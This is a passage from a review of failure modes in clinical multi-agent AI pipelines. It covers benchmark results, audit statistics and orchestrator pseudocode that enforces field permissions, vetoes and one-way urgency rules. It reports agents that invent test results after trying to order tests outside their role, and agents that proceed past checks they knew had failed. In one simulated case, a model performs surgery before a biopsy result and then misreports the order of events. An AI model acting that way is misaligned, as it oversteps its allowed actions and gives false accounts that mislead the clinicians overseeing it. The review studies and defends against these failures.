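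*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents that score well separately may not make a good pipeline. The study used real patient records from MIMIC-CDM, a dataset of 2,400 cases from one hospital in Boston. Every patient had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), pancreatitis or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel).

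The researchers divided diagnosis into three tasks. One agent requested examinations, blood tests and scans; another classified each laboratory value as high, normal or low; and a third produced a ranked list of diagnoses. They used 20 cases to develop the prompts and another 1,190 to test eight models on all three tasks. They then combined the best model for each task into a "Best of Breed" system, in which GPT-4o gathered information, GPT-4.1 interpreted the laboratory values and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis.

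On the remaining 1,190 cases, this system classified 85.5% of laboratory values correctly but put the right diagnosis first in 67.7% of cases. The top multi-agent system, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the first two tasks and GPT-4o for diagnosis, classified fewer laboratory values correctly (82.8%) but reached the right diagnosis in 77.4% of cases. The difference in diagnostic accuracy was 9.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.11 to 12.38).

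The top system was right in 174 cases that the Best of Breed system got wrong. In 81 of these, the Best of Breed system invented test results, and in 63 it gathered too little information. Over the whole test set, the Best of Breed system invented results in 165 cases (13.9%), compared with 5 (0.4%) for the top system. The diagnosis agent received too little information, tried to order tests, which its role did not allow, and then invented the results.

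Bedi and colleagues attribute the failure to poor compatibility between agents built on different models, and suggest that the diagnosis agent adapted badly to information from unfamiliar partners. None of their experiments isolated that cause, and their detailed results also support, at least in part, a simpler explanation. They chose the information-gathering agent because it covered many of the recommended types of test with few requests, but that measure had no detectable relationship with diagnostic accuracy.

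The candidate also had to cover more than half of the recommended types. GPT-4o covered 64% when it did all three tasks during selection, but only 46% as the first agent of the finished pipeline. It requested 1.7 laboratory tests per patient on average, while the corresponding agent in the top system requested 4.25. Other combinations show what happened when the researchers changed one agent and kept the other two:

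| Gathers information | Interprets laboratory values | Diagnoses | Recommended types of test covered | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 | 46% | 71.9% |

Replacing only the first agent recovered about five points, and replacing only the last with Llama recovered about four. This suggests that the first agent gathered too little information and that the diagnosis agent coped badly with the shortage. Systems with three different models had lower median accuracy (71.2%) than those with two (74.8%), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. Four of the six three-model systems used GPT-4o to gather information, compared with two of the twelve two-model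 systems, so any real difference could be due to the mix of models or to a weak first agent.

The study is now mainly of historical value. All its models are old, and its patients came from one hospital and each had one of only four conditions. The 77.4% system was the best of 25 competitors on the same test cases, which probably exaggerates its lead a little. But the Best of Breed system beat only two of those 25, so its poor result does not depend on the choice of opponent. The study did not measure overrides, and its percentages should not be applied to current systems. It still gives developers a good reason to test the whole pipeline, because an agent can behave differently when it handles only one part of the task.

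### An audit of 14,400 runs

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* also introduces MedAgentAudit, a method that checks agents' exchanges at fixed points while a system works. The researchers applied it to six existing systems, which reach a final answer in different ways:

| System | How it reaches a final answer |
|---|---|
| ColaCare | One agent combines the specialists' views, the specialists review the result, and another agent decides |
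| MAC | General experts debate until a supervisor finds agreement |
| HealthcareAgent | Reviewers check a first analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and errors, and a final agent combines everything |
| MDAgents | A moderator sends simple questions to one agent and harder ones to groups of specialists |
| MedAgents | One agent writes a joint report, and the specialists review it until they agree or reach a limit on rounds |
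| ReConcile | Agents read one another's answers, revise their own and vote, with more weight for confident votes |

The test used 100 questions from each of six datasets. Three datasets contained written questions from medical exams or research abstracts, and three contained questions about X-rays, scans or pathology images. With four models per dataset and six systems, this gave 14,400 runs. A "case" here is one run, meaning one system's attempt at one question, and not a separate patient. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are much newer than those in the Stanford study by Bedi and colleagues.

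The MedAgentAudit researchers collected 3,600 records of earlier runs to decide what to look for. GPT-5.2 listed the errors in 720 of them, and two clinical experts grouped these errors into ten types of failure. Two experts then looked for these types in further records. They agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) and found no new types.

An automated auditor based on Gemini 3 Flash checked the 14,400 runs. The table below lists the failures most relevant to overrides. The clinicians reviewed 20 sampled flags for each type of failure, and the last column shows how many they confirmed.

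| Failure | Share of audited cases | Flags confirmed by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported observation: an agent reports a finding that contradicts the text or image | 16.63% | 13 of 20 |
| Authority bias: the deciding agent relies on a colleague's role or style without checking the case | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| Self-contradiction: a conclusion changes between rounds without new information | 18.53% | 16 of 20 |
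| Neglected contradiction: the deciding agent accepts an agreed answer that rests on incompatible reasons | 5.48% | 17 of 20 |
| Suppressed correct minority: a wrong majority displaces a right minority view | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |

In the most common failure, found in 98.42% of audited cases, an agent restated an earlier view during discussion and added nothing new. This was not always harmful, since the earlier view could be right, but a restatement is not an independent review. In the formula above, such an agent would have h and c both close to zero. Its restatement leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the conclusion look better supported.

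Unsupported observations were much more common when the system had to read an image, with a rate of 36.14% for one set of radiology questions and about 3.5% for medical licensing questions. They usually appeared at the first reading and often persisted into later rounds. In one pathology case, the first agent chose the right answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp and described the image as a surgical scene. The other agents built on that description, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer. Scoring only the first agent's answer would have missed the misreading.

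### What the audit percentages count

MedAgentAudit reports percentages with different denominators. Unsupported observations occurred in 2,071 of 12,451 cases (16.63%), counting each case once no matter how often the failure occurred in it. The rate is 10.40% if every check is counted separately, including checks of several agents and rounds within one case. The case total leaves out another 1,949 runs, nearly all because MDAgents had classified the question as simple and given it to a single agent, so there was no collaboration to audit.

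Authority bias affected 28.76% of cases. When measured at each synthesis step, its rate rose from 35.30% in the first round to 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. Even the first-round rate is higher than the case-level rate, probably because some systems have no intermediate synthesis. HealthcareAgent, for example, combines its agents' work only once, at the end, and had a rate of 10.6%.

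The increase might mean that synthesis agents become more deferential as a discussion continues, but it could also reflect a change in the cases. Systems such as MedAgents stop when the reviewers agree, so only the cases still in dispute, which are probably harder, reach later rounds. Within MedAgents alone, the rate rose from 42.4% to 72.1%, so a change in the mix of systems can't fully explain the increase, but a change in the mix of cases still could. The same caution applies to neglected contradictions, which rose from 3.39% to 69.79% across the three synthesis rounds. Following the same cases from round to round would show whether the agents' behaviour changed.

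The 5.11% rate of suppressed correct minorities can make the risk look low because it covers all cases, and most have no correct minority, either because the agents agree or because the majority is right. If 10% of cases had one, the system would have lost about half of them. The harmful override rate should therefore be calculated only over cases with a correct minority. A corrective override rate would also require the number of wrong majorities that a synthesis agent corrected, but the audit looked only for failures.

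The auditor itself makes mistakes. To validate it, three clinicians judged each of 400 audited steps, 40 for each type of failure, without seeing the auditor's verdict. The auditor had flagged half of the steps. By majority vote, the clinicians found that 48 of the 200 flags (24%) were false alarms and that 6 of the 200 steps without a flag were failures.

These results correspond to an average sensitivity of 96.5% and specificity of 80.8% across the ten types, but half the steps in this sample had flags. In the full audit, most steps have no flag for the rarer failures, so even a low rate of missed failures could leave many undetected. The clinicians rejected 7 of 20 flags for unsupported observations, which suggests that the reported rate is too high. They also found the failure in 2 of the 20 steps without a flag, which would raise the estimate.

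The clinicians rejected 7 flags for authority bias and found no missed failures, so the true rate may well be lower than reported. But they often disagreed about authority bias (Fleiss' kappa 0.484), and 40 steps are too few to correct the rate precisely. Gemini 3 Flash, the auditor, was also one of the models being audited, and it may miss errors that it tends to make itself.

These are failures in the process, and some of the affected runs still ended with the right answer. All the runs used multiple-choice questions and none took place in a hospital, so the rates are not estimates of harm to patients.

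### How a synthesis agent loses a right finding

In one MedAgentAudit case, a radiology agent correctly identified on a brain scan that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged. Two other agents considered them normal. The synthesis agent sided with the majority and did not have to explain why it rejected the radiology agent's finding.

Following the expert can be as unsafe as following the majority. In another case, two specialists kept to the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the synthesis agent adopted the answer of the agent labelled "Radiology". All the agents ran on the same model, so the label was no evidence that this agent read scans better. The synthesis agent erred by relying on the label instead of checking the image.

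In one example of a neglected contradiction, three specialists chose the same answer to a cancer question but relied on incompatible rules for staging the lymph nodes. The synthesis agent described the conflict as a difference in terminology. The final answer overrode none of the three specialists' answers, but at least one specialist's reasoning had to be wrong, and a clinician reading the summary would not have known to check it.

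Suppose the same four agents work as a panel on the case of the invented patient who takes warfarin. The triage agent reports "urgent, possible bleed", while the diagnosis and medication-safety agents both favour a tension headache. The synthesis agent writes, "The assessments support a benign headache. Arrange routine follow-up." Both sentences sound like a summary, but the second replaces the triage agent's conclusion about urgency. A program that searched the output for words such as "override" or "disagree" would miss this silent override.

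A more careful summary could do the same harm. For example, "One assessment raised the possibility of a more serious cause" preserves the disagreement but omits the fall, the warfarin and the recommendation to scan the patient immediately. A reviewer would have to check each earlier finding, and the reasons it is urgent, against the summary to catch these omissions.

### Right answers from a corrupted record

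Agents often pass on a shared record along with an answer, and an error in that record may have no effect until another agent needs the affected fact. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this an off-query failure, in which the current answer is right but there is an error in a part of the record that the question did not use.

The researchers' benchmark, OffQuery, contains medical and disaster-response cases for which they know the complete, correct record. They put some facts in a shared record and divided the rest among several agents. In the main tests, one agent received misleading evidence, and the shared record also contained false statements that supported the same wrong answer. The researchers measured whether the system could identify the unreliable agent, rebuild the record correctly and answer a multiple-choice question.

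Averaged over 21 combinations of model and setting, ordinary collaboration answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, but it scored 43.1% for rebuilding the record and identified the unreliable agent 14.3% of the time. The gap was wider for GPT-5 on medical questions that could be answered from the shared information. It answered 86.2% correctly but scored 33.2% for the record and 10.9% for finding the unreliable agent. Judged by its answers alone, this system would have seemed far more reliable than it was.

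Wan and colleagues found that the false facts appeared much less often in the explanations for correct answers, which suggests that the systems had often bypassed the errors without correcting them. To see whether the errors mattered later, the researchers generated broader clinical plans from records that still contained false facts. They found that 43% of these plans were inconsistent with plans based on the correct record. The inconsistencies were not necessarily dangerous, but a clinician who had checked only the first answer would not have known about them. Deliberately adding errors to the record also lowered accuracy on later tasks, and correcting them raised it again.

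In the warfarin example, the record might wrongly state that the patient takes no blood thinners. An agent asked whether she needs a head scan could still answer "yes, urgently", because her age, the fall and the new headache are reason enough. That answer is right, so a test of the decision would count the case as a success. If the scan then shows a bleed, another agent may use the same record to plan her treatment and fail to recommend reversing the warfarin, a mistake that testing only the scan decision would miss.

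A record can deteriorate even when no source is wrong. When Wan and colleagues divided entirely reliable information among several agents, the agents' score for rebuilding the record was about 34% lower in two settings than that of a system that saw everything. Their accuracy on the immediate question was only 6.9% and 12.4% lower. The agents evidently lost facts as they exchanged information, and most of those facts were not needed to answer the question.

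The researchers also tested a repair method called ReGround. It looks for conflicts between the agents' private information and uses evidence from other agents to decide which source to distrust. It then checks the shared record one fact at a time, removes any that the trusted sources contradict or do not support, and answers the question from the repaired record. Compared with ordinary collaboration, ReGround improved the record's average score by 82.9% and accuracy on the immediate question by 17.6%, both in relative terms.

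The main tests favoured this method because exactly one agent was unreliable and the others together held enough evidence to expose it. A hospital record may contain several errors or repeat one error in many places. ReGround's rule is also clinically risky because it removes facts that no trusted source supports. If the patient's daughter is the only person who mentioned the warfarin, and only one agent has read her statement, this true fact could look unsupported.

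## Fixed permissions, vetoes and one-way rules

Telling agents to think harder or put the evidence first did little to stop them from abandoning correct answers, and a synthesis agent can drop a correct finding without comment. Developers can instead write limits into the orchestrator's ordinary code. Agents then submit proposals, and the code determines which ones change the patient's shared record. The same input always produces the same result, however persuasive an agent's explanation is. But the code can check only machine-readable input, and a wrong input can still produce a wrong result.

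### Why a written instruction is not enforcement

A prompt can influence what an agent does, but controlling what the rest of the system accepts from it takes an enforced limit. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act on the results of their own checks. Its 97 tasks come from industrial quality analysis, where standards state which checks must pass before an analysis is valid. For instance, an engineer should not calculate how well a process meets its specification while the process is unstable. Paired versions of a task bring the agent to the same step with different data, so that continuing is right in one version and wrong in the other.

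Thirteen models took the right route in 92% of the paired decisions that called for continuing, but in only 19% of those that called for stopping or changing course. Some of these errors began with a wrong calculation. In 272 decisions, however, the agent correctly computed and reported a failing check, yet took the right route in only 71 (26%). In 174 of the other 201, the failing result appears in the agent's log before the forbidden analysis.

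The scorer counted a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent left it out of its report. Peng and colleagues estimate from an expert review of a sample that, in its reports, the agent acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the decisions where it should have stopped or changed course (95% confidence interval 31% to 61%).

The default instructions did not tell agents that a justified stop counted as completing the task. When the researchers added this, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on decisions to stop or change course stayed at 23%. In a smaller test, a prompt that stated the prerequisite rules raised DeepSeek's accuracy on these decisions by 25 points, to 44%, with almost no loss of accuracy on its other decisions. The same prompt lowered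 Astra's accuracy on decisions to continue by 42 points. A developer who relies on such wording would have to retest it with every new model.

The benchmark also enforces some limits. In nine tasks, a program withheld the data for the next analysis until the agent declared that the prerequisite check had passed. The logs from all the runs show no unauthorised access to withheld data. However, the program relied on the agent's declaration, so a false declaration could have released the data. Withholding data also cannot help when the check and the forbidden analysis use the same data.

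Clinical agents similarly struggle to act on what they notice. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called WARD from 40 patient histories in hospital records. At each of 240 moments in these histories, a model saw only the information available by then and had to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's state and choose the next steps. When models recognised a relevant item, they still failed to respond to it in their later judgements 74% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. The task was hard, but three physicians who attempted it at 50 of the same moments outscored the average model by 19 points on choosing the next steps.

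Four models also managed ten of the cases through tool calls, and 28% of their actions ran into an unmet prerequisite. In one simulated case, GPT-5.6 Terra performed cancer surgery before the biopsy result was available. It then read the result and stated that the surgery had followed confirmation of the cancer. A gate that required the biopsy result before surgery would have blocked this error, but WARD did not compare written rules with enforced ones, so it cannot show how many errors a gate would prevent.

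*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using models that matched patients to scenarios in a clinical guideline. Adding the guideline's entry rules to the prompt raised exact agreement with the reference from 38.3% to 59.5%. A program that executed the rules reached 79.9%, and neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning brought the models to that level.

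### Five limits that code can enforce

Code checks the following limits without a language model's judgement, although an agent may have supplied the values that the code compares.

| Limit | Input | Check | Result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field permission | The agent, the field and the new value | May this agent write to this field? | Accept or reject the change | The agent puts the same conclusion in a field it may write to |
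| Locked source data | A proposed change to an original entry, such as a prescription | Does the entry belong to the source record? | Keep the entry and attach the objection as a note | The original entry is wrong |
| Veto | A complete proposal and a list of prohibitions | Does the proposal break a prohibition? | Block the proposal without replacing it | The patient's condition is missing from the data, or the delay does harm |
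| Precondition | The record before the next step | Does it contain the required facts? | Continue or wait | The field is full but its content is wrong or useless |
| One-way rule | The old and new levels of urgency | Is the new level lower? | Keep the higher level | False alarms accumulate |

Field permissions work best when each important conclusion has its own field with a fixed set of allowed values. If the diagnosis agent can't lower the urgency but can write a free-text explanation, it can still write "no need for a scan today". The urgency field would still contain "urgent", but the clinician would read the opposite in the explanation. The screen should show the urgency from the protected field, not from a synthesis agent's summary.

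There is some evidence that tying answers to source data helps. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, a system that answers patients' questions after they leave hospital. It checks medication statements against the prescription record and blocks replies about drugs the patient has not been prescribed. In tests on 400 real questions, removing this check lowered agreement with physicians' replies by 0.61 points on a ten-point scale, the largest loss from removing any single component. Another language model assigned the scores, which mainly reflected how much of the physician's information the reply covered. The result is therefore evidence that the check makes answers more complete, but only indirect evidence that it reduces harmful ones.

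### An orchestrator for the patient on warfarin

The program below applies all five limits to the invented patient. In the program, the diagnosis agent also drafts the treatment plan, and the medication-safety agent can block that plan but cannot write another.

```
level = {unset: 0, routine: 1, today: 2, now: 3}
record.urgency = unset

may_write = {
  triage:            [urgency, notes],
  test_interpreter:  [lab_summary, urgency, notes],
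  diagnosis:         [diagnosis, plan, urgency, notes],
  medication_safety: [urgency, notes]
}                      # no agent may write to medication_list

propose(agent, field, value):
  if field not in may_write[agent]:        return REJECT
  if field == notes:
      append (agent, value) to record.notes
      return ACCEPT
  if field == urgency:
      if value not in level:               return ASK_CLINICIAN
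      if level[value] < level[record.urgency]:
          append (agent, value) to record.notes
          return KEEP_HIGHER_LEVEL
  if field == plan and value continues warfarin
     and record has no head-scan report:   return WAIT
  record[field] = value
  return ACCEPT

release_plan():
  if record.urgency == unset:                  return ASK_CLINICIAN
  if coded_drug_check(record.plan) == FAIL:    return BLOCK
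  if medication_safety(record.plan) == REJECT: return BLOCK
  return SEND_TO_CLINICIAN
```

Suppose the triage agent has set the urgency to "now". The diagnosis agent then proposes a diagnosis of "tension headache", an urgency of "routine" and a plan to "continue warfarin". The code accepts the diagnosis because that field belongs to the diagnosis agent. It keeps the urgency at "now" and records the disagreement in the notes. It also holds the plan because the record contains no scan report. The urgency and notes should go to the clinician without waiting for an approved plan.

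The scan requirement is only an example, and clinicians would have to decide the real precondition. They would need to word it so that an entry reading "scan ordered" does not count as a scan report. While the plan is on hold, the patient may still take her next dose of warfarin at home unless someone acts. A faulty veto of a plan to withhold warfarin would have the same effect. A veto is safe only if the situation it leaves in place is safe, so each blocked plan needs a stated interim action and a person responsible for it.

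### Why urgency should be harder to lower than to raise

A one-way rule treats the two directions differently because the mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that the patient has an emergency, and let a needless escalation cost 1 unit. Suppose that missing an emergency costs 20 units. Keeping the case urgent has an expected cost of 1 − p, since the escalation is needless only if there is no emergency. Downgrading has an expected cost of 20p. Downgrading therefore pays only when

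20p < 1 − p, which gives p < 1/21, or about 4.8%

An agent that is 90% sure a headache is harmless should still leave the case urgent, assuming a missed emergency is 20 times as harmful as a needless escalation. If the ratio is R, the case should stay urgent when the probability of an emergency is above 1/(R + 1). That threshold is 4.8% when R is 20, 16.7% when R is 5 and about 1% when R is 100. An escalation would do more harm on a night when it kept another patient out of the scanner.

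This calculation justifies a strict threshold, but a complete ban on downgrades needs a further argument because some patients will have a probability of emergency below 4.8%. The case for a ban depends on what proportion of an agent's proposed downgrades are emergencies. Suppose that triage marks 1,000 cases urgent, of which 100 are emergencies, and a later agent proposes to downgrade 480 of them, including 30 emergencies. Accepting its proposals would save 450 units by avoiding needless escalations but lose 600 through missed emergencies, so the ban saves 150 units. If only 10 of 460 proposed downgrades were emergencies, accepting them would save 450 units and lose 200, so the ban would be worse. The break-even point is again one emergency in every 21 downgrades.

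Developers often will not know which side of that point an agent falls on. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ greatly in how readily they escalate, even within one family. The implicit thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those of two Qwen3.5 models by 25. Developers should therefore set the cost ratio in code, because a threshold left to the model could change with each new version. The tested models also misjudged their own accuracy, so a stated probability of 3% justifies a downgrade only if such estimates have proved reliable.

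In urgent care, a clinician who sees a needlessly escalated patient can correct the mistake, but a patient the system wrongly downgrades may go home before anyone reviews the case. A one-way rule is therefore a reasonable default until a developer has measured the downgrades and found them safe.

A one-way rule must distinguish enough levels of urgency. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage benchmark for Nigerian primary care, the small model Llama 3.1 8B assigned 77 of 100 emergencies to "refer today" instead of "refer now". It sent none of them home, so a score that counted only that mistake would rate the model as completely safe. Similarly, a rule that only prevented agents from changing "urgent" to "routine" would not stop them from changing "refer now" to "refer today".

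*KinyaMed* (2026) describes a triage system that enforces a one-way rule in its database. Certain terms in a patient's message raise the case to the highest urgency whatever the model concludes, and the database rejects any entry in which these term rules have lowered the urgency. The number of emergencies the rules catch depends on how well the list of terms covers what patients write. The system queues cases that the model could not classify after critical cases and before those the model labelled urgent. The software also will not start if its settings differ from those recorded with the model. The developers added this check after finding two similar mismatches in their own system.

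### The price of letting every agent raise the alarm

If any agent can raise the urgency and none can lower it, false alarms add up. Suppose four agents each wrongly escalate 5% of non-urgent cases, and their errors are independent. The probability that all four leave a non-urgent case alone is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so together they would wrongly escalate 18.5% of non-urgent cases. Ten such agents would wrongly escalate about 40%.

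In return, the system should miss fewer emergencies. If each agent misses 20% of them independently, all four miss the same one only 0.16% of the time. But agents that share a model, or read the same wrong medication list, do not fail independently. Suppose all four always miss the same 10% of emergencies, perhaps because the warfarin is missing from the record, and their other misses are independent. Each agent still misses 20% overall, but all four together miss 10%, more than 60 times the rate for fully independent agents.

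The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have an emergency. It keeps the penalty for a missed emergency at 20 units and assumes that false alarms remain independent.

| Arrangement | Missed emergencies | Needless escalations | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10 | 48 | 248 |
| Four independent agents | 0.1 | 176 | 178 |
| Four agents that share a blind spot | 5 | 176 | 276 |

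Missed emergencies and false alarms together do less harm with four independent agents than with one. If the four share a blind spot, the total harm is greater than with one agent, even though they halve the number of missed emergencies. Correlated false alarms would reduce that harm, since the agents would then escalate many of the same patients. But agents may overlook the same missing fact and still raise false alarms for different reasons, which is the worst combination. Developers therefore need to measure how often each agent misses an emergency and how often agents miss the same one.

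Answer substitution can create this correlation even between agents built on different models. Storing an agent's own urgency level before it reads the triage note would prevent this, but it would not correct an error in the record itself.

### Routers, gates and vetoes in published systems

An emergency router sends certain patients to a clinician before a language model can respond. In Healink, chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and suicidal thoughts trigger this handover, and the rest of the pipeline does not run. Because the triggers are hard-coded, no later agent can override them. Guan and colleagues present this as protection that holds however a patient phrases the message, but the router must first recognise the emergency, and a message such as "My head has felt strange since I fell" contains none of those four examples.

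Sixteen physicians rated the quality of written replies to 85 follow-up questions without knowing the source of each reply. Healink's replies averaged 4.62 to 4.93 out of 6, depending on the underlying model, and the original physicians' replies averaged 4.33. These scores do not measure how many emergencies the router caught.

A precondition can delay diagnosis until an agent has taken a full history. In *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) require eight facts about a symptom, including its onset, location and severity. If the triage agent tries to hand over too early, the code sends it back with a list of the missing items. They report 49.3% diagnostic accuracy for the complete system on 150 simulated patients, compared with 38.0% for a version without the precondition.

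The gate did not produce that gain on its own. The complete system also generated five sets of diagnoses and was scored as correct if any of them included the right diagnosis, whereas the version without the gate had one attempt. With the gate and one attempt, accuracy was 32.7%, 5.3 points lower than without the gate. The researchers did not test five attempts without the gate, so most or even all of the gain could have come from the extra attempts.

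The gate did make histories more complete, raising the average from 2.4 of the eight items to 6.4 with a single diagnostic attempt. The average stayed below eight because the test allowed diagnosis to begin after 15 turns even when items were missing. The code also marked an item as complete when the triage agent asked about it, before the patient had answered, so the item would have counted even if the patient replied "I don't know".

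Another precondition helped one model and hurt two others. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) required a model to rule out at least half of its candidate diagnoses before reaching a conclusion. In 200 cases from Traditional Chinese Medicine, the full procedure raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's two scores by about 0.27, entirely because the model finished answers it had previously left incomplete. The same procedure lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models, which already followed the required format, by 0.087 to 0.120. Further tests traced the drop to the restricted answer format. A precondition can therefore reduce accuracy even when the step it requires is sensible, so developers should compare each model with and without it.

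Vetoes suit treatments that a patient must not receive. *CORE-Acu* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies one to acupuncture recommendations. The system extracts the patient's conditions and the proposed needle points, then checks them against a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that includes more than 1,200 prohibited combinations. One prohibits needling a certain point on the hand during pregnancy. If the code finds a conflict, it returns the exact reason to the language model, which revises its proposal. After five unsuccessful attempts, the system withholds the recommendation and asks for human confirmation.

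In 1,000 test cases, Xu and colleagues found no rule violations in their system's output (95% confidence interval 0% to 0.37%), while GPT-4o, which had no veto, broke the rules in 8.5%. But the veto and the test used the same rules, so a working veto should leave almost no violations for the test to find. A system that withheld every recommendation would also have none. The result shows that the code enforced its rules, but it doesn't show that the rules were complete or medically correct. If the system failed to extract "pregnant" from the patient's description, a point prohibited in pregnancy would pass both the veto and the test.

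Some checks still need a language model, because code cannot judge whether an explanation makes sense. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, proposes a fixed order of authority between the two. In his system, PROCTOR, one agent drafts changes to another agent's instructions, a second agent can reject a draft but not write one, and only the orchestrator can apply it. A mechanical rejection overrides the second agent's approval, and never the reverse. If M and T are 1 when the mechanical checks and the reviewing agent approve, the orchestrator applies a change only when

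M × T = 1

For the patient on warfarin, the medication-safety agent could not approve a plan that failed the coded drug check, but it could still reject a plan that passed. This prevents a persuasive argument from overriding a known prohibition, but it also means that a false alarm from either the check or the agent can block a safe plan.

Wahi developed these rules over months of work on contract review, compliance and code assessment, and his account is a field report that includes no controlled medical test. One of his failures shows the danger of silent default values. An agent had replaced the entire marking scheme of an automated judge with a placeholder, so the judge's answers no longer contained ratings. The program silently entered a default rating of 3 each time. Because 3 happened to be close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program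 adopted the broken instructions. A clinical orchestrator that changed an unreadable urgency value to "routine" would make the same kind of mistake, so the pseudocode sends such values to a clinician.

### Inherited mistakes and unusual patients

Fixed rules can preserve upstream mistakes, but a one-way rule does so in only one direction. Any later agent can raise the urgency if triage wrongly writes "routine", but a wrong "now" stays until a clinician removes it. The rule prevents later agents from making any downgrade, harmful or corrective, while still allowing upgrades. This is worthwhile only where needless urgency does much less harm than a missed emergency. The same rule would work badly for choosing a diagnosis, since neither "migraine" nor "tension headache" is the safer default.

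Locking source data can preserve a dangerous error. If a patient takes warfarin but the medication list omits it, and no agent may change the list, every drug check will use the wrong list. But if agents can edit the list, one of them might delete a correct entry. A safer design keeps the original list and lets any agent attach a conflicting statement, such as a daughter's report that her mother takes a blood thinner. The drug check could then treat warfarin as possible until a person resolved the conflict.

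Fixed rules also serve unusual patients poorly. Healink is described as ending the session when asked about a drug outside the prescription record. It could therefore turn away a patient on warfarin who asked about an over-the-counter painkiller, although some of these painkillers increase the risk of bleeding. The guideline program in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* still disagreed with the reference in about one case in five. Language models may recognise a situation that the rules don't cover, and a system that relied on rules alone would lose that advantage.

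Code can accommodate such patients if cases that match no rule go to a person. The system should not treat a case as safe just because no rule applies, and a veto should include its reason so that a clinician can check whether it fits the case. The clinician also needs the power to downgrade a case or release a blocked plan, since no agent in the pipeline can do either. Whether this works depends on how many cases clinicians have to review. At a false-alarm rate of 18.5%, clinicians at a service that sees 200 non-urgent patients a day would have to reverse 37 needless escalations daily. Confidence thresholds and escalation tiers could automate some of these downgrades, but each exception would again make it possible for an agent to discard a correct warning.

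## Deciding case by case whether an override should stand

A fixed rule treats every case of a given kind alike. The one-way rule keeps the invented patient's headache urgent, but it also keeps a plainly harmless headache urgent until a clinician reviews it. Developers can reduce these unnecessary reviews by using evidence about the individual case to decide whether a later conclusion should replace an earlier one. The evidence might be a detector's assessment of the earlier message, a second answer reached independently, an agent's confidence, or a disagreement between agents. All four signals are sometimes wrong, in different ways.

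### Hiding a message judged unreliable

A message filter acts before the downstream agent answers. A detector, usually another language model, reads the upstream message alongside the evidence. If the detector flags the message as wrong, the orchestrator hides it and the downstream agent answers from the evidence alone. The downstream agent may copy a wrong message that the detector misses, and it loses information it may have needed when the detector flags a correct message.

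Let g be the average gain in accuracy from hiding a wrong message, and l the average loss from hiding a right one. The detector's precision, P, is the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. The average change over the flagged messages is

Pg − (1 − P)l

so filtering raises accuracy only if

P > l/(g + l)

Gong and colleagues could estimate both quantities because they knew which drafts in their handoff experiment were wrong. On BIRD, a database benchmark, hiding the wrong drafts raised gpt-4o-mini's accuracy by 10.9 points, and hiding the right ones lowered it by 20.7. The break-even precision is therefore 20.7/(10.9 + 20.7), or about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain was 1.7 points and the loss was 25.4, so the break-even precision is 25.4/(1.7 + 25.4), or about 94%.

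The two losses agree with the results for all questions together. Hiding every BIRD draft lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and 92 of the 150 drafts were wrong, so

(92 × 10.9 − 58 × l)/150 = −1.3

which gives an l of about 20.7. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where 16 of 120 drafts were wrong and hiding all of them cost 21.8 points, the same calculation gives 25.4. It also gives a loss of 18.9 points for MuSiQue, and so a break-even precision of about 74%.

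Gong and colleagues then tried a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no access to the correct answers. The last two columns show gpt-4o-mini's score on each benchmark before and after the system hid the flagged drafts.

| Benchmark | Wrong drafts | Break-even precision | Detector's precision | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 92 of 150 | 66% | 92% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 70 of 160 | 74% | 81% | 53.9% | 55.3% |
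| 2WikiMultihopQA | 16 of 120 | 94% | 35% | 74.2% | 73.0% |

Accuracy rose where the detector's precision was above the threshold and fell where it was below. But the changes on the last two benchmarks are too small to mean much, because the 95% confidence interval for each score extends about seven points either way. Rerunning the same receiver on the flagged questions scored 44.7% on BIRD, 55.3% on MuSiQue and 75.5% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Hiding the message was hardly better than this, so the second attempt alone may explain even the BIRD result.

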